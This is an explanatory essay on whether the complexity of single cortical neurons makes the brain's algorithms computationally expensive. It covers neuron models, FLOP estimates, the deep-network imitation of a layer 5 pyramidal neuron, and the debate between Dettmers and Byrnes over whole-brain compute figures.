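# Does the complexity of single neurons make the brain's algorithms expensive? Simulation cost and functional cost

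## Neurons, neuron models and two kinds of cost

Neurons are brain cells that receive electrical and chemical signals from one another and pass signals on. For decades, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to match what the human brain's neurons achieve together. Their estimates depend heavily on how much computation they attribute to each neuron. The artificial neural networks behind current AI systems use a very simple model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and responds to the total. Neuroscientists later trained artificial networks to copy the input and output of one simulated neuron from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Accurately copying it took a deep network, meaning one with several layers of artificial units, each layer feeding the next. This raises the question of whether a brain of 86 billion neurons would need 86 billion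 deep networks.

Some people say, or come close to saying, that the complexity of single neurons means the brain's algorithms take a great deal of computation to run. Others reply that doing a neuron's job is a different task from copying the neuron, and may take far less computation.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is less precise than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a count of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between about 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same technique on five female brains and counted 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty matters little to the argument, because the whole range spans less than a factor of two, while estimates of the cost of one neuron differ by several powers of ten.

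### How a pyramidal neuron works

Most of the argument concerns the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. Excitatory cells send signals that push other neurons towards firing. The pyramidal neuron's cell body, or soma, is shaped like a rounded pyramid. The neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites. Several short dendrites grow from around the base of the soma, and one long trunk rises from the top and spreads into a tree. A single thin fibre, the axon, carries the cell's signals away.

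Those signals are spikes, brief jumps in the voltage across the cell's membrane. A spike from another neuron travels along that neuron's axon to a synapse, a junction with a narrow gap. There, calcium flows into the end of the axon and triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the dendrite. Channels in the dendrite's membrane then open, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage of that small patch of dendrite rises or falls. Modellers usually express the size of the effect as one number, the synaptic weight.

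The current then spreads along the dendrite towards the soma and weakens on the way. If nothing else happened, dendrites would act as leaky cables, and the neuron would compute roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, with distant synapses counting for less. Neuroscientists long saw dendrites this way, according to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of dendrites and their possible uses in AI.

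Real dendrites also contain channels that open and close with the local voltage, so the effect of one input depends on recent activity at neighbouring inputs. The NMDA receptor is the most important case for the dispute about cost. It passes current only when the neurotransmitter glutamate has bound to it and the voltage of the surrounding membrane has already risen enough to drive out a magnesium ion that plugs the channel. A lone active synapse on a quiet branch therefore gets little current through its NMDA receptors. When several synapses close together are active at about the same time, each raises the voltage for the others, which unplugs more channels, lets more current flow and raises the voltage further.

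The result is an NMDA spike, which stays on the stretch of branch where it starts. Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues (2011), in *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model*, give its size as 40 to 50 millivolts and its duration as 50 to 100 milliseconds, and Hu and colleagues give its spread as about 30 micrometres. The same number of inputs scattered over the tree may not produce an NMDA spike. In the simulations of *Glutamate-Bound NMDARs Arising from In Vivo-like Network Activity Extend Spatio-temporal Integration*, steady background input lowered the number of coincident inputs needed to trigger one.

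Dendrites produce other local events. Calcium spikes start in the upper tree, last for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and can make the soma fire a burst. Sodium spikes are smaller and end within milliseconds.

All of this affects the voltage near the start of the axon. If that voltage reaches a threshold, which Naud and Gerstner place at around −55 to −50 millivolts, the neuron sends a full-sized spike down the axon; otherwise it sends nothing. A spike also travels backwards into the dendrites, where it can combine with new input to set off a calcium spike, so the cell's output affects how it responds to later input.

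A neuron's input-output mapping is the rule that turns the spikes arriving at its synapses into the spikes it sends. In a pyramidal neuron, that rule depends on how many spikes arrive and on where and when they arrive.

### Four kinds of model

The artificial unit of machine learning keeps the least. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

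$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

A common choice of $f$ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights represent synaptic strengths, and $f$ roughly represents the threshold. The model leaves out time, spikes and the layout of the dendrites.

An integrate-and-fire neuron brings back time and spikes. It has one variable, the voltage $v$, which input current $I$ pushes up and which leaks back towards rest:

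$$\frac{dv}{dt} = I + a - bv$$

When $v$ reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets $v$ to a lower value. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the resting level and the speed of the leak. The model represents the gradual build-up of input and the timing of spikes, but not their shape or the channels that produce them. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, listed twenty firing patterns that real neurons show in response to simple pulses of current, such as bursts, delayed spikes and thresholds that change with recent activity. The basic integrate-and-fire neuron can reproduce steady firing and very little else on the list, and he advised against using it in simulations.

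In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after studying the giant axon of the squid, the spike comes out of the currents themselves. *Low-dimensional models of single neurons* (2022) gives its central equation as

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -G_L(V-E_L) - G_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - G_Kn^4(V-E_K) + I$$

The left side is the rate at which the voltage $V$ changes, multiplied by the membrane's capacity $C$ to hold charge. The right side contains a leak current, a sodium current, a potassium current and any current the experimenter injects. Each $G$ is the maximum conductance of that type of channel, and each $E$ is the voltage at which its current changes direction. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ range from 0 to 1 and track how far the channels have opened or shut down. Each has its own differential equation that depends on $V$. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels,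 which raises the voltage further, until those channels shut down and the potassium current pulls the voltage back. The modeller therefore doesn't set a threshold, and *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?* uses this difference to distinguish the model from the integrate-and-fire family.

The basic Hodgkin-Huxley model still assumes one uniform voltage for the whole cell. Like the artificial unit and the integrate-and-fire neuron, it is a point neuron, which leaves out the dendrites and sums all inputs in one place. A point neuron therefore cannot represent which synapses are close together, or an NMDA spike that occurs locally in a dendrite.

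Compartmental models add back the neuron's spatial structure. The modeller starts from the anatomy of an actual cell and divides its tree into many short segments, each with its own voltage, channels and synapses. Current flows between neighbouring segments, and a computer solves the equations for all the segments together in small time steps. Herz, Gollisch and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations*, report that a complex dendritic tree takes more than 1,000 compartments. They add that models this large are too intricate to understand mathematically, and that models with only one or a few dendritic compartments are often enough to explain how the soma and dendrites interact.

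Even a compartmental model typically follows voltages and currents but leaves out most of the cell's chemistry. Nobody can check it against every input a real neuron might receive, either. Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that experimenters could not record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so the full input-output mapping of a real pyramidal neuron was unknown. Researchers who want complete input-output data take them from a compartmental model instead.

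### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The number of FLOPs measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s is the rate per second. Researchers often write "FLOPS" for both.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOPs. An artificial unit with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiply-accumulates, or about 2,000 FLOPs, each time it computes its output. Some papers count multiply-accumulates and others count FLOPs, so figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two because of the choice of unit alone.

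Izhikevich made the same kind of count for models of spiking neurons. One millisecond of an integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest spiking model, takes four FLOPs and one comparison with the threshold, if the total input current is already known. One millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1,200 FLOPs, because tracing the shape of each spike requires ten small steps of 120 operations each. Per second of simulated time, that is 4,000 FLOPs for the first model and 1.2 million for the second. A neuron model with a thousand Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would take 1.2 billion by plain multiplication, not counting synapses, extra types of channel or the currents between compartments. That is about 300,000 times as many FLOPs as the simplest model of a spiking neuron takes.

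Models that need more arithmetic do not always reproduce more firing patterns, though. Izhikevich's own model has two variables and takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, and he reported that with suitable settings it reproduces all twenty of his firing patterns. The Hodgkin-Huxley model can also reproduce all twenty, but it takes about ninety times as many FLOPs.

Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) raise a serious objection to that comparison in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*. When they considered accuracy and computational cost together for regularly firing neurons, the ranking reversed. The Hodgkin-Huxley model was accurate and needed little computation, while Izhikevich's model needed the most. They argue that the abrupt reset after each spike introduces a considerable error, and they conclude that FLOP counts indicate computational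 cost in theory but are a poor guide to it in practice. The two results can both be right, because reproducing the right kind of firing pattern is less demanding than getting the voltage and timing right. But a FLOP figure for a neuron means little unless we specify which features of its behaviour must be reproduced and how accurately.

### Simulation cost and functional cost

*Simulation cost* is the computation it takes to reproduce a system's physical behaviour at a chosen level of detail. *Functional cost* is the computation it takes to do the system's job by any method.

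To simulate a three-minute hourglass, a programmer would track the position, speed and contacts of thousands of grains through a long series of tiny time steps. To time three minutes, the programmer could instead start at 180 and subtract one every second. The computation needed to track the grains is the hourglass's simulation cost at the level of grains, and the 180 subtractions are an upper limit on its functional cost. The gap between the two is not a measure of how hard it is to time three minutes.

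Simulation cost has no single value because it depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A program that treated the sand as a smooth flow would need less computation than one that tracked grains, and one that tracked the molecules inside each grain would need vastly more. The same is true of a neuron, as the gap between 4,000 and 1.2 billion FLOP/s shows. Carlsmith meets this problem when he asks what computing power would be "equivalent" to a brain. If the machine must also work in a brain-like way, someone has to decide how brain-like, and he finds it hard to set a standard that isn't arbitrary and still gives one number.

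A different weakness of functional cost is that estimating it requires knowing what task the system performs. We know that an hourglass is for measuring time, so a simple countdown can replace it. But the countdown would be useless to a collector who wanted a record of the exact shape of the sand heap at every moment. Carlsmith notes that nobody knows what high-level task most circuits in the brain perform, especially those far from the senses and the muscles. The phrase "by any method" also covers methods that no one has found yet, so a low functional cost would not mean that anyone could write the program.

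An artificial network that imitates a neuron does not reproduce the voltages inside the dendrites, and its builders can use any internal method. But it must reproduce the neuron's whole input-output mapping, including any part that the rest of the brain never uses. The network's size is therefore a simulation cost at the level of input and output spikes. It measures the functional cost only if the neuron's job is to produce exactly that mapping.

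### Sufficient cost and necessary cost

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one after another takes 99 additions. This shows that 99 operations are enough to find the sum, but not that 99 are necessary. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division. A machine that had stored the answer, 5,050, would need no arithmetic, but it would need memory, which FLOP counts leave out.

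A working method thus sets an upper limit on the cost of a task. Proving that a task needs that much computation requires ruling out every method that uses less computation, including those nobody has thought of, and no one knows how to do that for most interesting tasks. This asymmetry recurs throughout Carlsmith's report, which illustrates it with a bridge. Someone who finds an old bridge of 100,000 bricks across a river learns that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many fewer would also be enough. Similarly, a network that copies a neuron accurately shows that a network of that size is enough for the mapping. If smaller networks fail, that is some evidence that the mapping needs a larger one, but a small network with a better design or better training might still succeed.

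Hardly anyone can prove how much detail a neuron model needs at minimum, so people's conclusions depend a lot on their starting assumptions. Carlsmith found that some of the experts he consulted start with simple neuron models and want a reason to add detail, while others start with the full biophysics and want a reason to leave anything out. The same evidence can fail to change either group's view.

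Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain uses close to the minimum resources any machine would need for those tasks. Carlsmith reports the claim but did not investigate it.

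## The experiment that matched one cortical neuron with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed measuring the complexity of a neuron's input-output mapping by how large an artificial network must be to copy it accurately. They trained networks of many sizes to find the size required. The three neuroscientists, all at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, posted a first version in April 2019 and revised it in March 2020. The journal *Neuron* published the work in September 2021, with some changes to the size of the network.

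### The neuron they copied

The neuron was a computer model that Etay Hay, Segev and colleagues had published in 2011. It used the reconstructed shape of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons are among the largest and most complex cells in the cortex, according to ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2021), a summary from the authors' brain research centre.

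The version of Hay's compartmental model that Beniaguev and colleagues ran had 639 segments and 12 types of ion channel in the dendrites, including several kinds of sodium, potassium and calcium channel. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, another study of the same model, lists these channels by name. The model fires spikes at the soma and can also produce calcium spikes near the top of its trunk.

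Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment. The excitatory synapses had two kinds of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA receptors pass current whenever glutamate binds to them, whatever the local voltage, while the current through NMDA receptors also depends on that voltage. In this model, the NMDA current fades with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for AMPA.

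Each synapse received spikes at random times around an average rate. The researchers varied that rate, sometimes every 10 milliseconds and sometimes only every second, to cover as many situations as possible. The model neuron received up to 800 excitatory and 800 inhibitory spikes per 100 milliseconds. That is as much input as 8,000 excitatory synapses would deliver at one spike per second each, plus 2,000 inhibitory synapses at four spikes per second each. The neuron responded with about one spike per second.

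Random input covers a wide range of patterns, but a neuron in a working brain doesn't receive such input, and the authors call it meaningless. Their accuracy figures measure how well the network copies the neuron's response to noise.

### What the network had to predict

The researchers divided time into one-millisecond steps. For each step, the network received a table of ones and zeros showing which synapses had received a spike in each of the preceding milliseconds. It had to predict from this table whether the neuron would fire in that step and the voltage at the soma.

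A unit in the first layer of such a network computes

$$h(t) = f\left(\sum_{s}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} w_{s,k}\,x_s(t-k)\right)$$

Here $x_s(t-k)$ is 1 if synapse $s$ received a spike $k$ milliseconds ago and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the length of the window in milliseconds. The unit has a separate weight $w_{s,k}$ for every synapse at every delay. These weights form the unit's filter, the pattern of input in space and time that it responds to most.

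Training adjusted the weights to reduce a combined penalty for errors in predicted spikes and voltages. The authors trained many networks for two to seven days each on graphics processors and tested all of them on simulations not used in training.

They measured the voltage error in millivolts and the accuracy of spike prediction by the area under the curve (AUC). For every millisecond, the network outputs a score for how likely a spike is. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher score than a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Perfect prediction gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

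An AUC of 0.99 means that about ten of every thousand silent milliseconds score higher than an average spike. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes the target as "99% accuracy", which could suggest that the network gets 99 of every 100 spikes right. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because the neuron fires in only one millisecond out of a thousand, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. To turn scores into spikes, the researchers chose a threshold that let through 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds, which gives about two false alarms per second when the neuron fires only once.

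Many of those false alarms may be real spikes predicted slightly too early or too late. The authors point out that a network that predicted every spike one millisecond late would get none of them right by this count, even though its output would be almost perfect. They therefore also compared the timing of the two spike trains directly.

### One unit, one layer, seven layers

The experiment started with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses. A network trained on 5,000 seconds of its activity needed only a single hidden unit with a window of 80 milliseconds. The network recovered the neuron's known rule from examples alone. The hidden unit's filter gave excitatory inputs positive weights and inhibitory inputs negative weights, and both faded exponentially with delay, at the rate voltage leaks away in the integrate-and-fire model.

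For the layer 5 neuron, they first tried fully connected networks, both deep and wide, but none fit well. They then got a good fit with a temporal convolutional network, a deep network that slides the same filters along the input and computes each output from only a fixed window of past inputs. The successful network in the 2020 version had seven layers of 128 channels, where a channel is one unit applied at every moment. Its voltage predictions had a root mean square error of 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation.

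They then removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, leaving only AMPA receptors at its excitatory synapses. They raised the input to bring the firing rate back to one spike per second. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did as well on this neuron as the seven-layer network had on the full one. The table gives the spike results from the 2020 version. The last column converts each AUC into the number of silent milliseconds per thousand that score higher than an average spike.

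| Neuron model | Network | AUC | Silent milliseconds per 1,000 that outscore a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 unit | 0.9971 | 3 |
| Layer 5, full | 1 layer of 128 | 0.9769 | 23 |
| Layer 5, full | 7 layers of 128 | 0.9911 | 9 |
| Layer 5, no NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 | 0.9913 | 9 |
| Layer 5, no NMDA receptors | 4 layers of 64 | 0.9959 | 4 |

On the full neuron, the one-layer network ranked the great majority of milliseconds correctly, but it made about two and a half times as many ranking errors as the seven-layer network. Even without NMDA receptors, the layer 5 neuron was harder to copy than an integrate-and-fire neuron. A single unit could not copy it, and four layers did better than one. So NMDA receptors account for most of the extra depth needed, though other mechanisms in the dendrites and soma add some.

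### Why NMDA receptors make the difference

The current through an AMPA receptor depends little on activity at neighbouring synapses, so a weighted sum of the inputs predicts the response of a neuron with only AMPA receptors fairly well. NMDA receptors make nearby synapses affect one another, so a network has to detect many combinations of inputs at particular places and times and compute their combined effect at the soma. Because the NMDA current fades slowly, even inputs tens of milliseconds apart can affect each other.

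The filters show that NMDA receptors also made the network account for input to the apical tuft, the far upper branches of the tree. Without NMDA receptors, the first-layer units gave almost no weight to synapses on the tuft. Those synapses carried almost no information about when the neuron would fire, even though the neuron model still produced an occasional calcium spike. With NMDA receptors, some units responded strongly to the tuft and ignored the lower branches, while others did the opposite. The filters for the tuft were also wider in time, which suggests that the exact timing of input matters less there.

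A small network can copy a single branch with NMDA receptors. The authors placed nine synapses on one branch of another model, this one of a pyramidal neuron from a mouse's visual cortex. A network with one hidden layer of four units predicted the resulting voltage at the soma. One unit summed very recent input near the soma, and another summed recent input near the tip. A third responded to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip towards the soma. The last responded to prolonged input near the tip combined with a precisely timed input closer to the soma.

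If four units are enough for one branch, the seven layers probably come from many such branches interacting in one tree. The published paper's highlights, as reproduced in the forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, also attribute the depth to the interaction between NMDA receptors and the shape of the dendrites. The authors describe the branches as matching their input against a set of templates, each a pattern in space and time.

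### Unfamiliar inputs

A network with millions of weights might learn patterns that hold only in its training data. The researchers tested for this with the single-branch network, which they had trained on random input. They gave it sequences in which the nine synapses each received one spike, in varying order and exactly five milliseconds apart. Random input almost never produces such a sequence. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulated values, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had designed for these sequences.

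The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), also reports that the network that copied the whole neuron performed well on inputs far outside its training distribution. This is evidence that the network learned something close to the neuron's rule. ELSC overstates the result by taking it to show that the network "captured fully the complexity of the neuron", because the network still made errors on inputs like those it was trained on.

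### The size and speed of the network

People quote different sizes for this network, partly because it changed between versions. The 2020 version has seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 units. In the published version, the authors give a range of five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine reports up to 256 units per layer and about 1,000 units in most of the networks. A summary from the authors' centre, ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, gives about 600 to 900 units.

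The number of layers needed also depends on the accuracy required. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study that used its own newly trained four-layer version, notes that the original networks come close to their best performance with only four layers.

The network is larger than its unit count suggests because each unit can have thousands of weights. The single unit that copied the integrate-and-fire neuron had 8,000 input weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of 80 delays. The layer 5 neuron had more than ten times as many synapses, and each unit in the first layer needed a separate weight for every synapse at every delay. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports, based on the published code, that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters. The four-layer version in that study had far fewer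 units but 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of one.

Although the network was large, it ran much faster than the model it copied. A forum post on *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* quotes the authors as reporting a speed-up of about 2,000 times. In the 2020 version, they wrote "several orders of magnitude" instead. The network is faster because it doesn't compute the voltages inside the dendrites.

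The factor of 2,000 is a ratio of running times, not FLOPs, so it depends on the hardware and software used on each side. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, another group fitted a network that does keep a running state to a different layer 5 model. According to a review of that study, the network was over 10,000 times faster than the standard simulator, but it ran on a graphics processor, while the simulator ran on a single ordinary processor.

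### What the authors claimed

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested using the size of the imitating network as a measure of a neuron's computational power. They called this size an upper bound, because a much smaller network might copy the neuron just as well and their training might have failed to find it. They had also searched only two families of networks, and thought a wider search would probably find simpler ones. They released their simulated inputs and outputs to help others look.

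London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between the number of layers and the complexity of a network is not obvious, so nobody can say how much complexity a fifth layer adds. The need for 1,000 artificial units also doesn't mean that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as one unit. A network with a single, enormously wide layer might match the neuron too, though it would probably need much more data and training time. London was not sure that five to eight layers would be the final number.

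Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough, and London said that the team tried many designs and "mostly failed", so they did not pick a deep network for effect.

The upper bound also applies only to the model. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told the magazine that it compares one model with another and that real neurons might be even more complex. Hay's model has fixed synapses, for example, while real synapses change with experience, so a network that copies the model perfectly could still be a poor copy of the rat's neuron.

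The researchers also concluded that cortical networks are deeper, and potentially more powerful, than a map of their connections suggests. They proposed using the imitating network to teach a neuron a task such as classifying handwritten digits. *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint from the same laboratories, examines what a neuron could usefully compute.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

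The group also used the method to compare species. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three per species from each of four cortical depths. They posted the study as a preprint in December 2024 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 under a different title.

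They used the same size of network for every neuron, three layers of 128 units, and measured its error instead of looking for the right size for each neuron. They simulated 12,000 ten-second runs of each neuron, used 10,000 for training, and adjusted the inputs so that every neuron fired about once per second. Training all the networks in the study took about 2.3 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

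They turned the result into Functional Complexity Index. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page on which the authors released their trained networks, gives the formula as

$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}(1000\,(1-\text{AUC}))}{\log_{10}(1000\,(1-0.9))}$$

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9, so a higher value means the network copied the neuron less well. The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. The two groups didn't overlap in the released results, where the lowest human value is 0.3146 and the highest rat value is 0.2510.

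Converted back, the averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons, so the same network made about twice as many ranking errors on a typical human neuron as on a typical rat neuron. This doesn't mean that human neurons do twice as much computation. The authors say that the values depend on the network they chose, although the ranking of the neurons stayed almost the same when they tested some of them with two-layer and seven-layer networks.

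Size was part of the explanation, as the total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index. But giving all 24 neurons rat synapses made the gap between the species much smaller, so much of the gap came from the synapses. The human synapses in the models let more current through, and their NMDA receptors responded more steeply to voltage. Together these two properties raised complexity a lot, though either alone raised it only slightly.

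The result therefore depends on measurements of human synapses, and the evidence is mixed. Aizenbud and colleagues cite one study that found steeper NMDA receptors in human neurons and another that suggests the opposite. Their models also left out voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites, because few models with such channels have been checked against experimental data from human cells.

Hebrew University announced the paper in a 2026 press release headlined "The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell". The university also suggested that the work may inspire AI systems built from more powerful units. The study shows that models of human neurons are harder for one particular network to copy. It did not measure intelligence, or anything that a circuit of these neurons does.

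The comparison also shows that a layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors doesn't always take five to eight layers to copy. One of the 12 rat neurons is a layer 5 cell from Hay's 2011 work, with NMDA receptors but without the voltage-dependent channels in its dendrites. On this cell, the three-layer networks reached AUCs of 0.996 to 0.997, according to Hugging Face, compared with 0.991 for seven layers on the full model. The input and the synapses also differed between the two studies, so we can't attribute the improvement to the missing channels alone.

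## The case that the brain's algorithms are expensive

Beniaguev and colleagues showed that a deep network could copy one model neuron and that the smaller networks they tried did worse. To conclude from this that the brain's algorithms need vast computing power, we need several more premises. People who find the conclusion plausible rarely write them out, but the strongest version of the argument would go like this:

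1. Copying the input-output mapping of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron takes a deep network with millions of weights. (*Measured*, for one computer model and the networks the researchers tried.)
2. Real neurons are at least as hard to copy as that model. (*Assumed.*)
3. The network is large because the mapping is complicated, and no much cheaper program produces the same mapping. (*Assumed*, with some support from the experiment.)
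4. The brain's other neurons cost about as much on average. (*Assumed.*)
5. The brain's algorithms use each neuron's whole mapping, at about the accuracy of the copy. (*Assumed.*)
6. No other algorithm does the brain's job with far less computation. (*Assumed.*)

If premises 1 to 5 hold, running the brain's own algorithms takes as much computation as running tens of billions of deep networks. The same conclusion about the functional cost of the brain's job also requires premise 6.

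Real neurons are probably at least as hard to copy as the model, which has fixed synapses and leaves out most of the cell's chemistry. The size of the network also seems to reflect the neuron's complexity and not just the method, since the same method found much smaller networks for simpler neuron models. There could still be a program that needs less computation and that nobody has looked for.

The premise about other neurons is false as stated. In a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers writes that about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Granule cells are tiny, with about four dendrites and 15 synapses each. But this correction is small, since counting only the quarter of neurons that he places in the cerebrum reduces the total by a factor of four.

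The last two premises matter far more. No experiment on an isolated neuron could establish them, because they concern what the rest of the brain does with a neuron's output and algorithms that people may not have invented yet.

### From one network to a whole brain

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network of the 2020 preprint would cost to run. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, the number of multiply-accumulates is

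$$1278 \times 35 \times 128 \;+\; 6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

The first term covers the first layer, where each of the 128 units receives the last 35 milliseconds of input from all 1,278 synapses. The second term covers the other six layers, where each unit receives the last 35 milliseconds of output from the 128 units in the layer below. The total matches the network's 9.2 million adjustable parameters because a convolutional network uses each weight once per time step.

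Running the network takes about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, counting two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate. Running one such network for each of the brain's roughly $10^{11}$ neurons would take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith finds this figure interesting but does not consider it strong evidence. He estimates a probability below 10 per cent that matching the brain's performance on tasks requires more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

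The computation needed per neuron depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the neuron. If the later four-layer version also uses each of its 31 million weights once per 0.2-millisecond step, it needs about $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, 17 times as much as the original. On the other hand, at most about 1 per cent of the entries in the original network's input table were ones, since the neuron received no more than 16 spikes per millisecond. A program that skipped the zeros would avoid nearly all of the first layer's computation, which is more than half of the total.

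It isn't clear that the network needs less arithmetic than the direct simulation it replaces. At Izhikevich's 1.2 million FLOP/s per Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, simulating the model's 639 segments would take about 0.8 billion FLOP/s. That figure leaves out the synapses and some other computations, which would have to raise it 24-fold to match the network's FLOP count. They might, but the network's shorter running time doesn't prove that they do.

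### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

Dettmers had arrived at almost the same total four years before the first version of the preprint, by a different route. He compared a neuron to a small convolutional network. In his account, synapses supply the input and dendritic branches act as filters. Dendritic spikes do something like max-pooling, a step in which a network keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. He then multiplied these factors:

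| Factor | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $8.6 \times 10^{10}$ | Neurons in the brain |
| 200 | Computations per neuron per second |
| 10,000 | Synapses per neuron |
| 5 | Recent time steps of input at each synapse |
| 250 | Dendritic branches per neuron (50 dendrites with 5 branches each) |
| 5 | Recent time steps at each branch |

The product is $1.075 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. Dettmers called it a lower bound because it leaves out learning, the shape of the dendritic tree, signals that travel back from the soma, and the proteins and genes that change how a neuron responds.

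Some of the factors are inconsistent with each other. Dettmers gives 200 as an average number of spikes per second when he describes an older estimate, but Carlsmith puts the average at about 0.1 to 1. The figure makes more sense as one computation every 5 milliseconds. Dettmers gets the five time steps by converting the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object into 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames per second. So a time step lasts 33 milliseconds in one part of the calculation and 5 milliseconds in another. Using 33 milliseconds throughout would reduce the total by a factor of almost seven.

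Dettmers concluded from his total that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached $0.58 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s on a benchmark he considered realistic, so computers would have to double in speed 21 times to reach his lower bound. They would do so in 2037 on the fastest trend he considered and in 2078 on the slowest. He thought the slowest trend might be about right, and that a date after 2100 was possible because the true requirement was higher than his lower bound.

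Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Comments on the Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021) that the calculation includes much work that no sensible program would do. He made three objections.

Most importantly, the formula multiplies synapses by branches, so it counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, even though each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could instead add up the input on each branch and then combine the branches. This would reduce the count from 10,000 × 250, or 2.5 million, to roughly 10,000 + 250, a factor of about 240.

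The formula also recomputes the effect of the past at every step. It uses five steps of history for synapses and five for branches, which makes 25 combinations. A program could instead update a running state, as an integrate-and-fire model does with its voltage. This would remove most of the factor of 25.

Finally, most synapses at any moment have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them reduces the computation by about another factor of ten. The three savings multiply to about 60,000, and Byrnes puts the reduction at around 50,000. Byrnes, who says he has never simulated a neuron, asked readers not to treat Dettmers's figure divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, because he was disputing that figure and had no alternative to propose.

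The objection to multiplying synapses by branches seems right, because dendritic events such as NMDA spikes are local and most synapses affect distant branches only through a combined signal. Branches influence one another, but even a program that considered every pair of branches would handle 62,500 pairs, far fewer than 2.5 million. The multiplication matters most for Purkinje cells, the largest neurons of the cerebellum. Dettmers gives each one 100,000 synapses, 1,000 dendrites and about ten branches per dendrite. By the same formula, the brain's 100 million Purkinje cells alone would need $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s, about half of his total for the whole brain, although only roughly one neuron in 860 is a Purkinje cell.

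Dettmers's own post supports Byrnes on stored history. Dettmers writes that a simple step-by-step solution of the neuron's equations is very efficient and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution, which he describes as computationally very complex, because engineers know how to train convolutional networks. But they can also train networks that keep a running state, so learning doesn't require the stored history.

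The saving from silent synapses is less certain in practice. A comment on the forum post *Thoughts on Hardware Compute Requirements for AGI* points out that graphics processors reach their top speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every entry in the matrices. A program that skips most synapses does fewer FLOPs, but it may use the hardware much less efficiently.

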